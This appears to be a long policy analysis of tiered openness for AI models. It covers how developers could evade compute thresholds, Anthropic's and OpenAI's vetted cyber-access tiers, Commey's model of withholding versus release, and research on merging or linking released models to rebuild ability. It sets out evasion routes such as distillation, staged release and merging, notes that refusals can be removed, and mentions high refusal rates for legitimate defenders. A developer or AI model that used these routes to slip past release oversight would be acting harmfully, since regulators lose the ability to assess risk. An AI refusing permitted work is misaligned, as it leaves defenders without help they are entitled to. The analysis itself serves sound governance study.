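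A relative line would work less well as a release rule, because the open tier would rise with the frontier even if the models in it had become dangerous. In the example, the line ends up allowing models at more than 3,000 times the original limit, measured in today's compute. A one-year delay would have the same effect on the open tier. At the recent pace, the strongest open model would improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. A relative line would also keep the best models closed even if all of them were harmless.

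A threshold set relative to the best existing models makes more sense for cyber operations, where defenders can use the delay to repair their software, than for biology. A regulator who wanted one would therefore also need a fixed limit on hazard, so that no model above that limit could be released openly just because better ones existed.

### Staying under the line

The Hyperdimensional commentary *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. They already want to do so to save money, so a regulator will rarely be able to tell evasion from good engineering. It makes more sense to base rules against evasion on the finished model than on the developer's motives.

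ChinaTalk warns that developers could design models to fall just under China's limit of two trillion parameters. Cutting a model from 2.1 to 1.9 trillion parameters and training it on about 10% more text would use the same compute and might reduce its capability only slightly. Adding a compute limit, and restricting models that exceed either limit, would prevent this only if the compute limit is low enough. None of the four Chinese models over two trillion parameters has reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute limit in the draft would not cover slightly smaller versions of them.

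Sparse models use little compute for their size, so a compute threshold can miss them. A limit on total parameters, including inactive ones, would counter this. Hooker also wants regulators to count the compute used to train every expert in the model, not just those active for a given answer. That prevents some undercounting, but sparse models keep their main advantage, which is that each expert processes only part of the training text. To stay under both the compute and parameter limits, a developer would have to make the model smaller or train it less, and would probably lose some capability.

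A developer can train a large model privately, then distill it by using its outputs to train a smaller model that falls below the compute threshold. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At that ratio, distilling a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DistilBERT is old and tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for a leading assistant.

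Regulators could test the smaller model directly, which is more reliable than adding the larger model's training compute to its total. The larger model may belong to another company that keeps the figure secret, and some of its outputs may have reached the smaller model through ordinary web pages. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, the EU's AI Act already allows for direct testing, because benchmarks and other indicators can bring a model under the stricter rules even if its compute is low.

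A developer can also start from somebody else's published model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a rule that counted only the new training would miss nearly all the compute used to make the model. The alternative is to add up the compute from every stage, whoever paid for it, but this becomes difficult when a model has passed through several developers.

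A model can often do better if it uses more computation when it runs, either by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. Its training compute doesn't include this extra computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

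In 2024 they expected such improvements to be incremental and unlikely to let a model skip several generations, which now looks too confident. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Those models also had extra training, so the gains can't all be credited to longer reasoning. Longer reasoning also has limits, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) casts doubt on whether a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times more computation per answer.

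Counting the computation used to run a model would be a poor rule for open weights, because the total depends on what each user does and the developer can't cap it. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about tenfold for future improvements, which would lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴. Assessors could also test each model before release with as much computation per answer as a well-funded attacker could afford. They would have to raise that amount for later models as computing became cheaper.

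## What keeping a model behind an interface buys

The developer of a model in the closed tier decides who can use it and what it will do for them. The most developed examples come from cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a program that lets vetted defenders do more with its models than the public can.

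### Who gets restricted cyber access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company shared it with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

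In October Anthropic moved to three levels of access, which it describes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised test attacks on an organisation's systems | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
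| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The Glasswing members go into Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every new application for that level together with the US government.

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations supply their business registration. For Red Team Access, a security firm also needs evidence of its competence, such as a testing accreditation. A smaller firm without an accreditation can still apply if, among other requirements, it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers.

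By default, approved users may use the model only on their own organisation's systems, and a firm needs separate approval to use it for clients. Anthropic forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

A provider needs records to detect violations. Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default, although some can keep existing exemptions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar reason to be careful about customers whose data it doesn't retain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI's more permissive models may come with limits on use without data retention.

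With these checks, a developer can verify a customer's identity more easily than the customer's permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence in both.

### One model, several sets of permissions

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to a request can depend on the user's level of access. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the standard version of GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but wouldn't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, would do both.

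Some refusals come from filters around a model, which the developer can relax for a particular account. Others come from the model's training and remain when the filters are removed. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Daybreak Red, the upper level of its program. Daybreak Blue, the lower level, mainly removes the filters.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version of GPT-5.6 answered a set of advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, the same model with Blue access answered 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. The low figure for Blue shows how much a developer can withhold from people it has already verified. However, OpenAI wrote the test itself and chose requests well beyond routine defence, so the figure doesn't measure how useful Blue is for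 routine work.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic can offer the two versions separately because it hosts the model. If it published the weights, everyone would have the model underlying both.

A developer can also offer fine-tuning through its API. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains an adapted copy on its own servers, and the customer uses the copy without receiving it. The developer can inspect the examples, test the adapted copy and delete it if necessary. But the customer gets only the kinds of training the developer supports. Solaiman and colleagues count unrestricted fine-tuning among the benefits of running a model locally.

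Researchers and auditors can get special access too. Anthropic runs a separate verification program for life scientists. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could test the model's abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

### Who has to wait

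All this machinery can keep a model from people for a while, but some of them will find something equivalent elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model to compare how the delay affects different groups:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model.
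- **Opportunistic adversaries** have few resources and mostly misuse what is easy to get.
- **Defenders** are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection.

The developer already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and can choose among four policies:

1. Under controlled access, it keeps the model hosted or otherwise restricted.
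2. Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later.
3. With safeguarded open weights, it publishes immediately and leaves the default safeguards in place, although sophisticated users can remove them.
4. With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes immediately with few safeguards.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ_S and defenders at a constant rate λ_D, so the average wait for a group with rate λ is 1/λ years. His starting values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70 per year, which give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

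If adversaries have several independent routes to a substitute, λ_S is the sum of the routes' rates. Suppose theft contributes 0.20 per year, distillation 0.30 and foreign models 0.45. Making theft impossible would reduce λ_S from 0.95 to 0.75, which would lengthen the average wait only from 1.05 to 1.33 years.

Commey then measures how much time each group can expect to have the capability under restriction. Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ, so a group's discounted access is

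A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With his ρ of 0.35, this comes to about 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 years for defenders, compared with 1/ρ, or about 2.86 years, for someone with access from the start. Because A always rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

### Why faster adversaries don't settle it

A λ_S greater than λ_D is not enough to justify publishing a model, because the advantage only compares defenders with adversaries. Restriction delays defenders longer in this case, but it may also delay adversaries considerably, and publication ends both delays.

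Suppose the model is worth one unit of capability to anyone who has it. The expected capability that immediate release adds for a group after t years is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute:

added capability = e^(−λt)

At the starting rates, release adds 0.39 units for sophisticated adversaries after one year and 0.50 for defenders. Opportunistic adversaries gain nearly the full unit because they have almost no chance of finding a substitute. The access comparison covers only the first two groups, so it may leave out the group that gains most from release.

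A unit of capability may also be more useful to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release still adds more for adversaries (0.68 units) than for defenders (0.61 units).

A simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, shows what the delay is worth. The share of sophisticated adversaries' discounted harm that withholding prevents is

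ρ / (λ_S + ρ)

which is 27% at the starting values. Release is better only if its other effects are worth more than that 27%. These include stronger defence and wider commercial use, minus opportunistic misuse and any lasting harm from being unable to recall the weights. As λ_S rises, withholding prevents less, so there may be a rate at which release becomes the better choice. There may also be no such rate. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

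If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding one doesn't reduce that state's capability. Withholding can still be justified by the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents, but the developer has to weigh those benefits against the defence that open release would have provided.

Keeping a model behind an interface also brings in money, whether or not it improves security. Commey points out that a developer with hosted customers earns subscription revenue and gathers usage data, while the benefits of wider defence go mostly to other people. The developer might therefore restrict a model more than is good for society. A company that profits from widespread adoption is tempted to restrict it too little, because other people would bear much of the harm from misuse.

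### The defender-first window

A defender-first window is an attractive compromise because it would give defenders a head start and everyone else the weights eventually. Anthropic's early Glasswing access resembles that head start, although Anthropic didn't promise to publish Mythos's weights.

Defenders benefit from an exclusive head start only if they put working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey calls the defenders' deployment rate μ and the length of the window τ. The probability that a representative defender finishes in time is

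P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender beats the adversaries when there is no deadline, and the rest accounts for the deadline.

Take a one-year window with μ = 0.5, so that deployment takes two years on average, and λ_S = 4, so that adversaries need three months. Then

P = 0.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11

An endless window would hardly help, because the fraction at the front is itself only 1/9. The same formula gives much better odds when defenders are quick:

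| Average deployment time | Average time to a substitute | Window | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 2 years | 3 months | Endless | 0.11 |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 3 months | 0.42 |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 0.70 |

The last two rows use Commey's starting values. It is hard to tell whether those values are realistic for cybersecurity. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, but a flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone has written and tested a fix and installed it on the affected machines. If models speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, access alone won't raise μ very much.

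The formula also covers only one representative deployment. Fifty large companies might all finish in time while thousands of hospitals and small firms remain exposed. Commey accounts for coverage separately, but he doesn't model leaks from the selected defenders. He therefore wants developers to tie a window to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than just choosing a date.

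### What 2,048 sets of assumptions show

Commey's full model compares all four policies by putting a value on defence, misuse, other benefits and irreversible losses. At his starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly higher than safeguarded open weights. The model allowed windows of up to two years, and Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation.

He then varied 13 of the inputs together, at 2,048 points spread across chosen ranges, and recorded the best policy at each point:

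| Policy | Share of points where it is best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the policies work and did not estimate them from data. Nobody knows how likely each set of assumptions is, so these shares are not probabilities, and the 43.6% is not a developer's chance of being right to publish.

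The shares also depend on the ranges, so an analyst could make either openness or control look better by changing only these. When he narrowed the ranges, controlled access was best at only 7.7% of points, and when he widened them it was best at 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

It is more informative to see which inputs matter. The following table divides each range into quarters and shows how often controlled access is best:

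| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Losses from failures of the closed system | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Adversaries' substitution rate relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The case for control therefore depends more on opportunistic misuse than on how fast sophisticated adversaries catch up. This is awkward for both sides, because much of their public argument is about rival states.

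The result for safeguarded open weights assumes that default safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse across the 2,048 points, which may be too generous. An amateur doesn't have to remove a safeguard if someone else has published a version of the model without it, as people did with gpt-oss. If such versions are easy to find, the true figure could be lower than 30%, and the case for control or delay would be stronger.

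The design also favours openness because it assumes some extra benefit from wider access at all 2,048 points, and Commey keeps the order of the policies' benefits fixed. He calls this his most consequential structural assumption. The model is best used for identifying what a developer would need to know before choosing a policy.

### Two models with the same score

Commey's model has an important implication for tiered openness: two equally capable models may deserve different treatment. Imagine two models with the same score on a test of hacking ability. For the first, adversaries have few alternatives and defenders have many, so λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5. For the second, the rates are the other way round. If each model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release adds the following after one year:

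| | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Second model | 0.22 | 0.82 |

A rule based only on the score would put both models in the same tier. Depending on the threshold, it could lead to releasing the first model, which mostly helps adversaries, or withholding the second, which mostly helps defenders. The risk of opportunistic misuse could still justify keeping both closed, but an assessor would have to examine that risk separately.

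A hazard test is still necessary, because a model that can't help an attacker doesn't need restricting. For models that can, the assessor should also ask who could get the same help elsewhere, and how soon. The assessor has to answer this for the particular task, because a foreign model that finds software flaws just as well may be no substitute for one that can carry out a whole intrusion.

The effect of releasing a model also depends on who can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, so a criminal group or a small hospital might download it but be unable to run it. Commey suggests reviewing a release decision if someone publishes a comparable model, if the cost of running one falls sharply, or if promised defences fail to appear.

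Nobody has good figures for λ_S or λ_D. Open models lag by four to seven months on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. If adversaries also waited that long on average, λ_S would be between 1.7 and 3, well above Commey's starting value. At the upper end, withholding would prevent only about 10% of sophisticated adversaries' harm in the simplified version. But Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute. Developers could start to supply the missing data by recording how long defenders take to deploy repairs and how often hosted models refuse legitimate work.

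### Privacy, price, exclusion and dependence

The records that let a developer detect misuse also give it sensitive information about its customers. A company that uses a hosted model to check its security may be sending the developer a list of its unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the records on infrastructure they control. This would reduce the exposure, but customers would still have to accept automated monitoring of the records there.

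Hosted access can be cheap for occasional users, who pay by the token and don't have to buy hardware, but heavy use can be expensive. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs $120. The same job would have cost $375 on Mythos Preview at its original price. Commey cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute didn't run the open models through the services that advertise those prices, so the real costs may differ.

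Vetting inevitably excludes some legitimate users. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's more permissive levels. OpenAI requires individuals seeking Blue access to have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. It doesn't let approved users pass their access on to customers. Defenders outside these programs can still use the standard models, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have met high refusal rates across leading models. Hugging Face ran into the same problem during an attack.

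Each developer decides how many people its program excludes. While only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, OpenAI was trying to make its cyber tools more widely available through several levels of verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two companies were responding to similar risks, and neither had to justify its choice to the people it turned away.

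Customers also depend on the developer to keep the service running. OpenAI will remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its cyber models, from its API in February 2027, and customers have to move to another model before then.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers the same day, according to MeriTalk. About two weeks later, the government let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a first group of around 100 organisations. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, became available again worldwide on July 1.

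Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order also affected the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, which had been using the latest version of Mythos. Customers who relied on either model had no copy of the weights to run instead.

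## Rebuilding general ability from separately released parts

Keeping general-purpose models behind hosted access achieves little if people can build an equivalent from the openly released narrow ones. An assessor might approve for open release one model that only writes code, another that only does mathematics and a third that only answers medical questions. Somebody could then try to combine them into a single model that the assessor would have kept closed.

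There are three main ways to rebuild general ability from separately released models: combining their weights, using them as experts in a larger network, or training new connections between different networks. These methods usually require the weights of every part, unlike systems in which separate models pass work to one another.

### Merging weights

Merging works on copies of one base model that people have fine-tuned for different tasks. For each copy, you subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. You then add these differences back to the base, multiplying each by a number λ that sets how much it counts:

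θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the fine-tuned copies.

If a base model had only two weights, (2, 5), fine-tuning it to recognise cars might give (3, 5), and fine-tuning it to recognise traffic signs might give (2, 4). The differences from the base would be (1, 0) and (0, −1). With both λs set to 1, the merged model would be (3, 4), which keeps both changes. But if the traffic-sign training had produced (1, 5), its difference would be (−1, 0). The two changes would cancel out, and the merged model would be the same as the base.

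Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tested this on CLIP, a general image classifier, with eight tasks such as recognising cars, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Merged pairs of specialist models kept an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The merged models needed no further training, though choosing λ required some spare examples. The changes for different tasks were nearly independent, which may be why they cancelled each other out so little.

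The result was still an image classifier, so this is a modest gain in breadth. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, combined more distant skills. They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, so they merged a Japanese model with two English maths models. Other groups had made all three by fine-tuning the same base, Mistral-7B. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese:

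| Model | Score on Japanese maths (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the shared base | 2.0 |
| Japanese model | 9.6 |
| First maths model | 18.4 |
| Second maths model | 30.0 |
| Merged model | 52.0 |

The merged model also beat all three parts on a set of general Japanese tests. The researchers found it with an automated search that tried 1,000 merge settings on 1,069 practice problems and kept the best. Merging took little compute compared with making the parts, since the Japanese model alone came from a version of Mistral that had been trained on another 100 billion tokens of Japanese text.

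Researchers are still improving these methods. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says that a merged model should ideally match its individual specialists, and argues that current ways of combining the differences fall short of their potential. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) presents a way to fine-tune models so that they are easier to combine later.

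### Assembling experts

Merging puts every skill into one set of weights. The alternative is to keep the specialist models separate and choose which to use for each piece of text.

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, copied a partly trained language model eight times and trained each copy on a different kind of text, such as court opinions. To predict the next word, their system averages the experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts that suit the text so far. Suppose that a document looks 90% likely to be legal. If the legal expert gives the word "hereinafter" a 30% chance and another expert gives it 1%, the combined chance is

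0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.27

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words. With 1.3 billion parameters per expert, the eight experts reached an average perplexity of 14.6 across 16 kinds of text. A single model of that size, trained for the same number of steps, reached 16.3.

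Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, put the experts inside one network:

1. They made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B and trained them on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, using between 42 and 210 billion tokens each.
2. They took the layers they expected to be most specialised from each copy and placed them side by side. They averaged the remaining weights.
3. They added the original Llama-2 as a fourth, generalist expert.
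4. They trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens, so that a router could learn which two experts to use for each token.

The average score across several kinds of test rose from 40.7 for Llama-2 to 47.9 for the combined model. Specialising had made some of the experts narrower. Llama-2 scored 58.5 on a set of trivia questions, while the maths expert scored 37.1 and the code expert 29.9. An assessor measuring breadth would have found the code expert less general than Llama-2, the model it came from. The combined model recovered these losses and scored higher than Llama-2 on world knowledge overall.

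The final joint training uses all the experts' data, which is an obstacle for strangers who want to combine their models. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, found a way to skip it, so that organisations with private data, such as hospitals, could contribute to a model without sharing that data. Each organisation starts from the same public model with seven billion parameters, freezes its weights and trains a new expert alongside it. Every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, so the experts also work reasonably well with one another.

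With seven experts, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 51.3 without any joint training, and to 52.4 after some tuning of the router on public data. The latter is a relative gain of about 24%, but the paper's abstract gives 41%, which doesn't match these averages. The researchers first tested three experts, then added four more.

Ordinary specialist models, each trained on one of the seven datasets, all had lower average scores than the public model, ranging from 29.5 to 41.8. A regulator could therefore correctly find that each specialist was less capable overall than a model already available, and still miss what the seven datasets could produce together.

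However, the experts must be designed to work together. In a smaller experiment, the combined model averaged 46.7 with coordinated training and 38.8 without it, while the public model alone averaged 36.9.

### Connecting different networks

Merging requires models of the same design, but a developer can connect different networks by training a link between them. Many systems that answer questions about pictures connect a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers but can't write text. The language model can't process images by itself, so the link adds layers that let it use the encoder's numbers as it writes. Flamingo, a vision and language model from 2022, used such layers. Most of the breadth in this kind of system comes from the language model, so publishing the encoder alone wouldn't give anyone a general assistant.

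In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) linked a small language model to a large one without changing either model's weights. The first part of the link converts the small model's internal values to a size that the large model can use. The second part selects the relevant values and adds them to the large model's own.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the small model to memorise 25,000 code words, each of which stood for a number. The large model could do arithmetic but didn't know the code words. They then asked for the answers to sums written in code words:

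| Task | Small model | Large model | Linked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing code words with numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Arithmetic with ordinary numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic with code words | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The examples used to train the link between the two models covered only 20% of the code words. Testing each model separately would have correctly suggested that neither could do the final task alone, but they could do it once connected.

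The gains on more realistic tasks were much smaller. On school maths problems in ten less common languages, the small model averaged 5.0%, the large model 22.5% and the linked pair 25.0%. On a code completion test, they scored 19.5%, 16.4% and 22.5% respectively.

This method requires access to the internal values of both models. People could therefore use it to attach a downloaded specialist model to an open general-purpose model, but not to an assistant that they could reach only through an ordinary API.

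### Where the generality comes from

All of these results rely on a general model somewhere:

| Study | General model | Its role | Training needed to join the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | CLIP | Shared base | None |
| Akiba and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Shared base | None, but a search over 1,000 settings |
| Li and colleagues | A partly trained language model | Shared base | None |
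| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Shared base and one of the experts | 80 billion tokens |
| Shi and colleagues | A public 7B model | Shared base and one of the experts | None, or 5 billion tokens for the router |
| Bansal and colleagues | A larger version of PaLM 2 | Hub that uses the specialist | A small share of the specialist's data |

Two networks that start from different random weights may store similar knowledge in different places, so adding their weights usually produces nonsense. *No Train but Gain* (2024) explicitly requires a shared starting point for merging. The studies therefore mostly show people recombining specialisms that grew out of a general model, and they don't show general ability arising from narrow parts. These methods couldn't merge a bird identifier with a speech transcriber, and linking the two would at best produce a system that identifies birds and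 transcribes speech.

The best counterexample is a version of Li and colleagues' experiment in which they skipped the shared training and trained each expert from scratch on its own kind of text. The experts' combined predictions were still better than those of a single model with the same training budget at all four sizes they tried. At the largest size, average perplexity was 15.6 for the combined experts and 16.3 for the single model.

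This is weak evidence that breadth can come from separate parts. On kinds of text that none of the experts had trained on, the combination beat the single model at only two of the four sizes. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can carry out useful tasks. Each expert was a language model trained on a large collection of one kind of text, which already made it much broader than a bird identifier. When the researchers averaged the experts' weights instead of their predictions, perplexity rose into the thousands, making the resulting model useless.

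Researchers can download a general base model for free, so they have had little reason to try harder to build general ability from strictly narrow parts. The lack of a successful example is therefore weak evidence that it can't be done. It also matters less in practice, because anyone who wants a general model to act as the hub can already choose from several, and no new rule can recall them. So a regulator mainly needs to know how much a new part would improve the best open general model.

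So far, it seems that parts can help a lot with particular skills without bringing a small model up to the frontier. Akiba and colleagues' merged model scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on Japanese maths (52.0 against 50.4) but well below GPT-4 (78.8), even though they had optimised it for that task. All the experiments with public model sizes used models that are small by 2026 standards. It is unclear whether the same methods would help a leading open model as much, since it may already have most of the skills that a specialist model could add.

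### Releasing a model in instalments

A developer whose finished model would fail a release test might try to publish it in pieces. It could release a modest base model first, then add one expert every few months. It could also publish adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that attach to a base model, or the differences between fine-tuned weights and the base.

Weight differences are especially hard to cover with a release rule. In the earlier example, the car specialist's difference was (1, 0). This isn't a working model, so an assessor who tried to run it alone would find no abilities, but anyone with the base model could add the two and get the full specialist. The DialoGPT release had a similar weakness, since users only needed to find the missing piece.

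Shi and colleagues' design would suit a release in instalments very well, although they built it for a different purpose. The finished model has 37 billion parameters, but each of the seven added experts has only about 4.3 billion:

(37 billion − 7 billion) ÷ 7 ≈ 4.3 billion

A regulator would struggle to tell evasion from an honest project of this kind, because in both cases small modules appear one at a time and work best together. An honest developer may also have good reasons not to publish everything at once, such as waiting for another hospital's permission to use its data.

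Separately released models can form a capable combination even if their publishers didn't plan it. Akiba and colleagues built a Japanese maths model from the models of independent publishers, none of whom had released theirs for that purpose. A rule against deliberate splitting wouldn't have applied to any of them.

### Counting a family's compute together

One response is to add up the training compute of a base model and everything made from it. The models in *Branch-Train-MiX* show what difference this makes. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token:

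| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Maths expert | 201 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ |
| Code expert | 210 billion | 8.8 × 10²¹ |
| Wikipedia expert | 42 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Joint training | 80 billion | 5.3 × 10²¹ |
| Total | | 1.08 × 10²³ |

The total is just over the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses as a sign of generality, but no single stage reaches that figure. Adding the base model's compute to each expert's wouldn't be enough either, since the code expert and its base come to about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. The regulator would have to count the experts together to reach the threshold.

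This could easily penalise developers who aren't trying to evade anything. Suppose a company publishes versions of the same base model for several small languages, training each on 50 billion tokens. The eighth version would push the family over the threshold, even if it were no more capable than the first and nobody had any use for combining them.

The problem would be worse if the family included other people's models. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face fine-tuned from the same version of BERT, an early language model. Under a rule that added them all up, a university might be unable to publish its model because of what strangers had already released. Counting only one developer's releases would be fairer, but it would miss combinations like the Japanese maths model.

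### The European rule for modified models

The European Commission's limit for modifications, a third of the original training compute, has the opposite weakness. The Commission uses this limit only to decide who takes on a developer's duties, but a release rule could use the same limit.

Experts can stay under this limit separately while exceeding it together. In *FlexOlmo*, the public model was trained on one trillion tokens and each expert on 50 billion. Going by tokens alone, each expert took about 5% of the original training, and all seven took 35%. A company that made all seven would exceed the one-third limit if a regulator added them up, but seven companies that made one each would all be far below it.

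Merging takes so little compute that the test misses it almost entirely. Combining three models with seven billion weights each takes fewer than 10¹¹ operations, only a few per weight. A search like Akiba and colleagues', which involved over a million practice answers, would take far more. At 500 tokens per answer, it would still take only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama-2 7B.

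The rule therefore burdens honest developers very little, and hobbyists can merge models without hiring a lawyer. But a merged model can be much better than any of its parts, and no one takes on new duties for it. Lowering the limit from a third to, say, a hundredth wouldn't help and would burden many people who do ordinary fine-tuning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing ability scores before and after a modification. That would work better here, because the jump from 30.0 to 52.0 would be obvious. But someone has to run the tests, and people merge models constantly. Akiba and colleagues report that by 2024 merged models dominated one of the main leaderboards for open language models. Requiring a full assessment of each merged model would probably end this kind of experimentation. It might make more sense to require one only when someone distributes a merged model widely or markets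 it for a sensitive field.

### Testing likely combinations

Assessors could instead test each new part together with other available parts before its developer publishes it. They couldn't test every combination. When Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models compatible with one base, they found 427. That already gives

427 × 426 ÷ 2 = 90,951

possible pairs, before anyone tries combining three or more.

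The merging method also matters. Akiba and colleagues tried two standard methods, without a search, on the same three models as in their main experiment. One scored 4.4% on Japanese maths and the other 35.2%, compared with 52.0% for their own method. An assessor who tried only the first would have concluded that the models couldn't be combined.

A single search can include many models, though, which makes the number of combinations more manageable. When the researchers added eight irrelevant models to the three useful ones, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%, still higher than any of the parts scored alone. So an assessor could search a new model together with ten plausible partners and have a fair chance of noticing a worrying combination.

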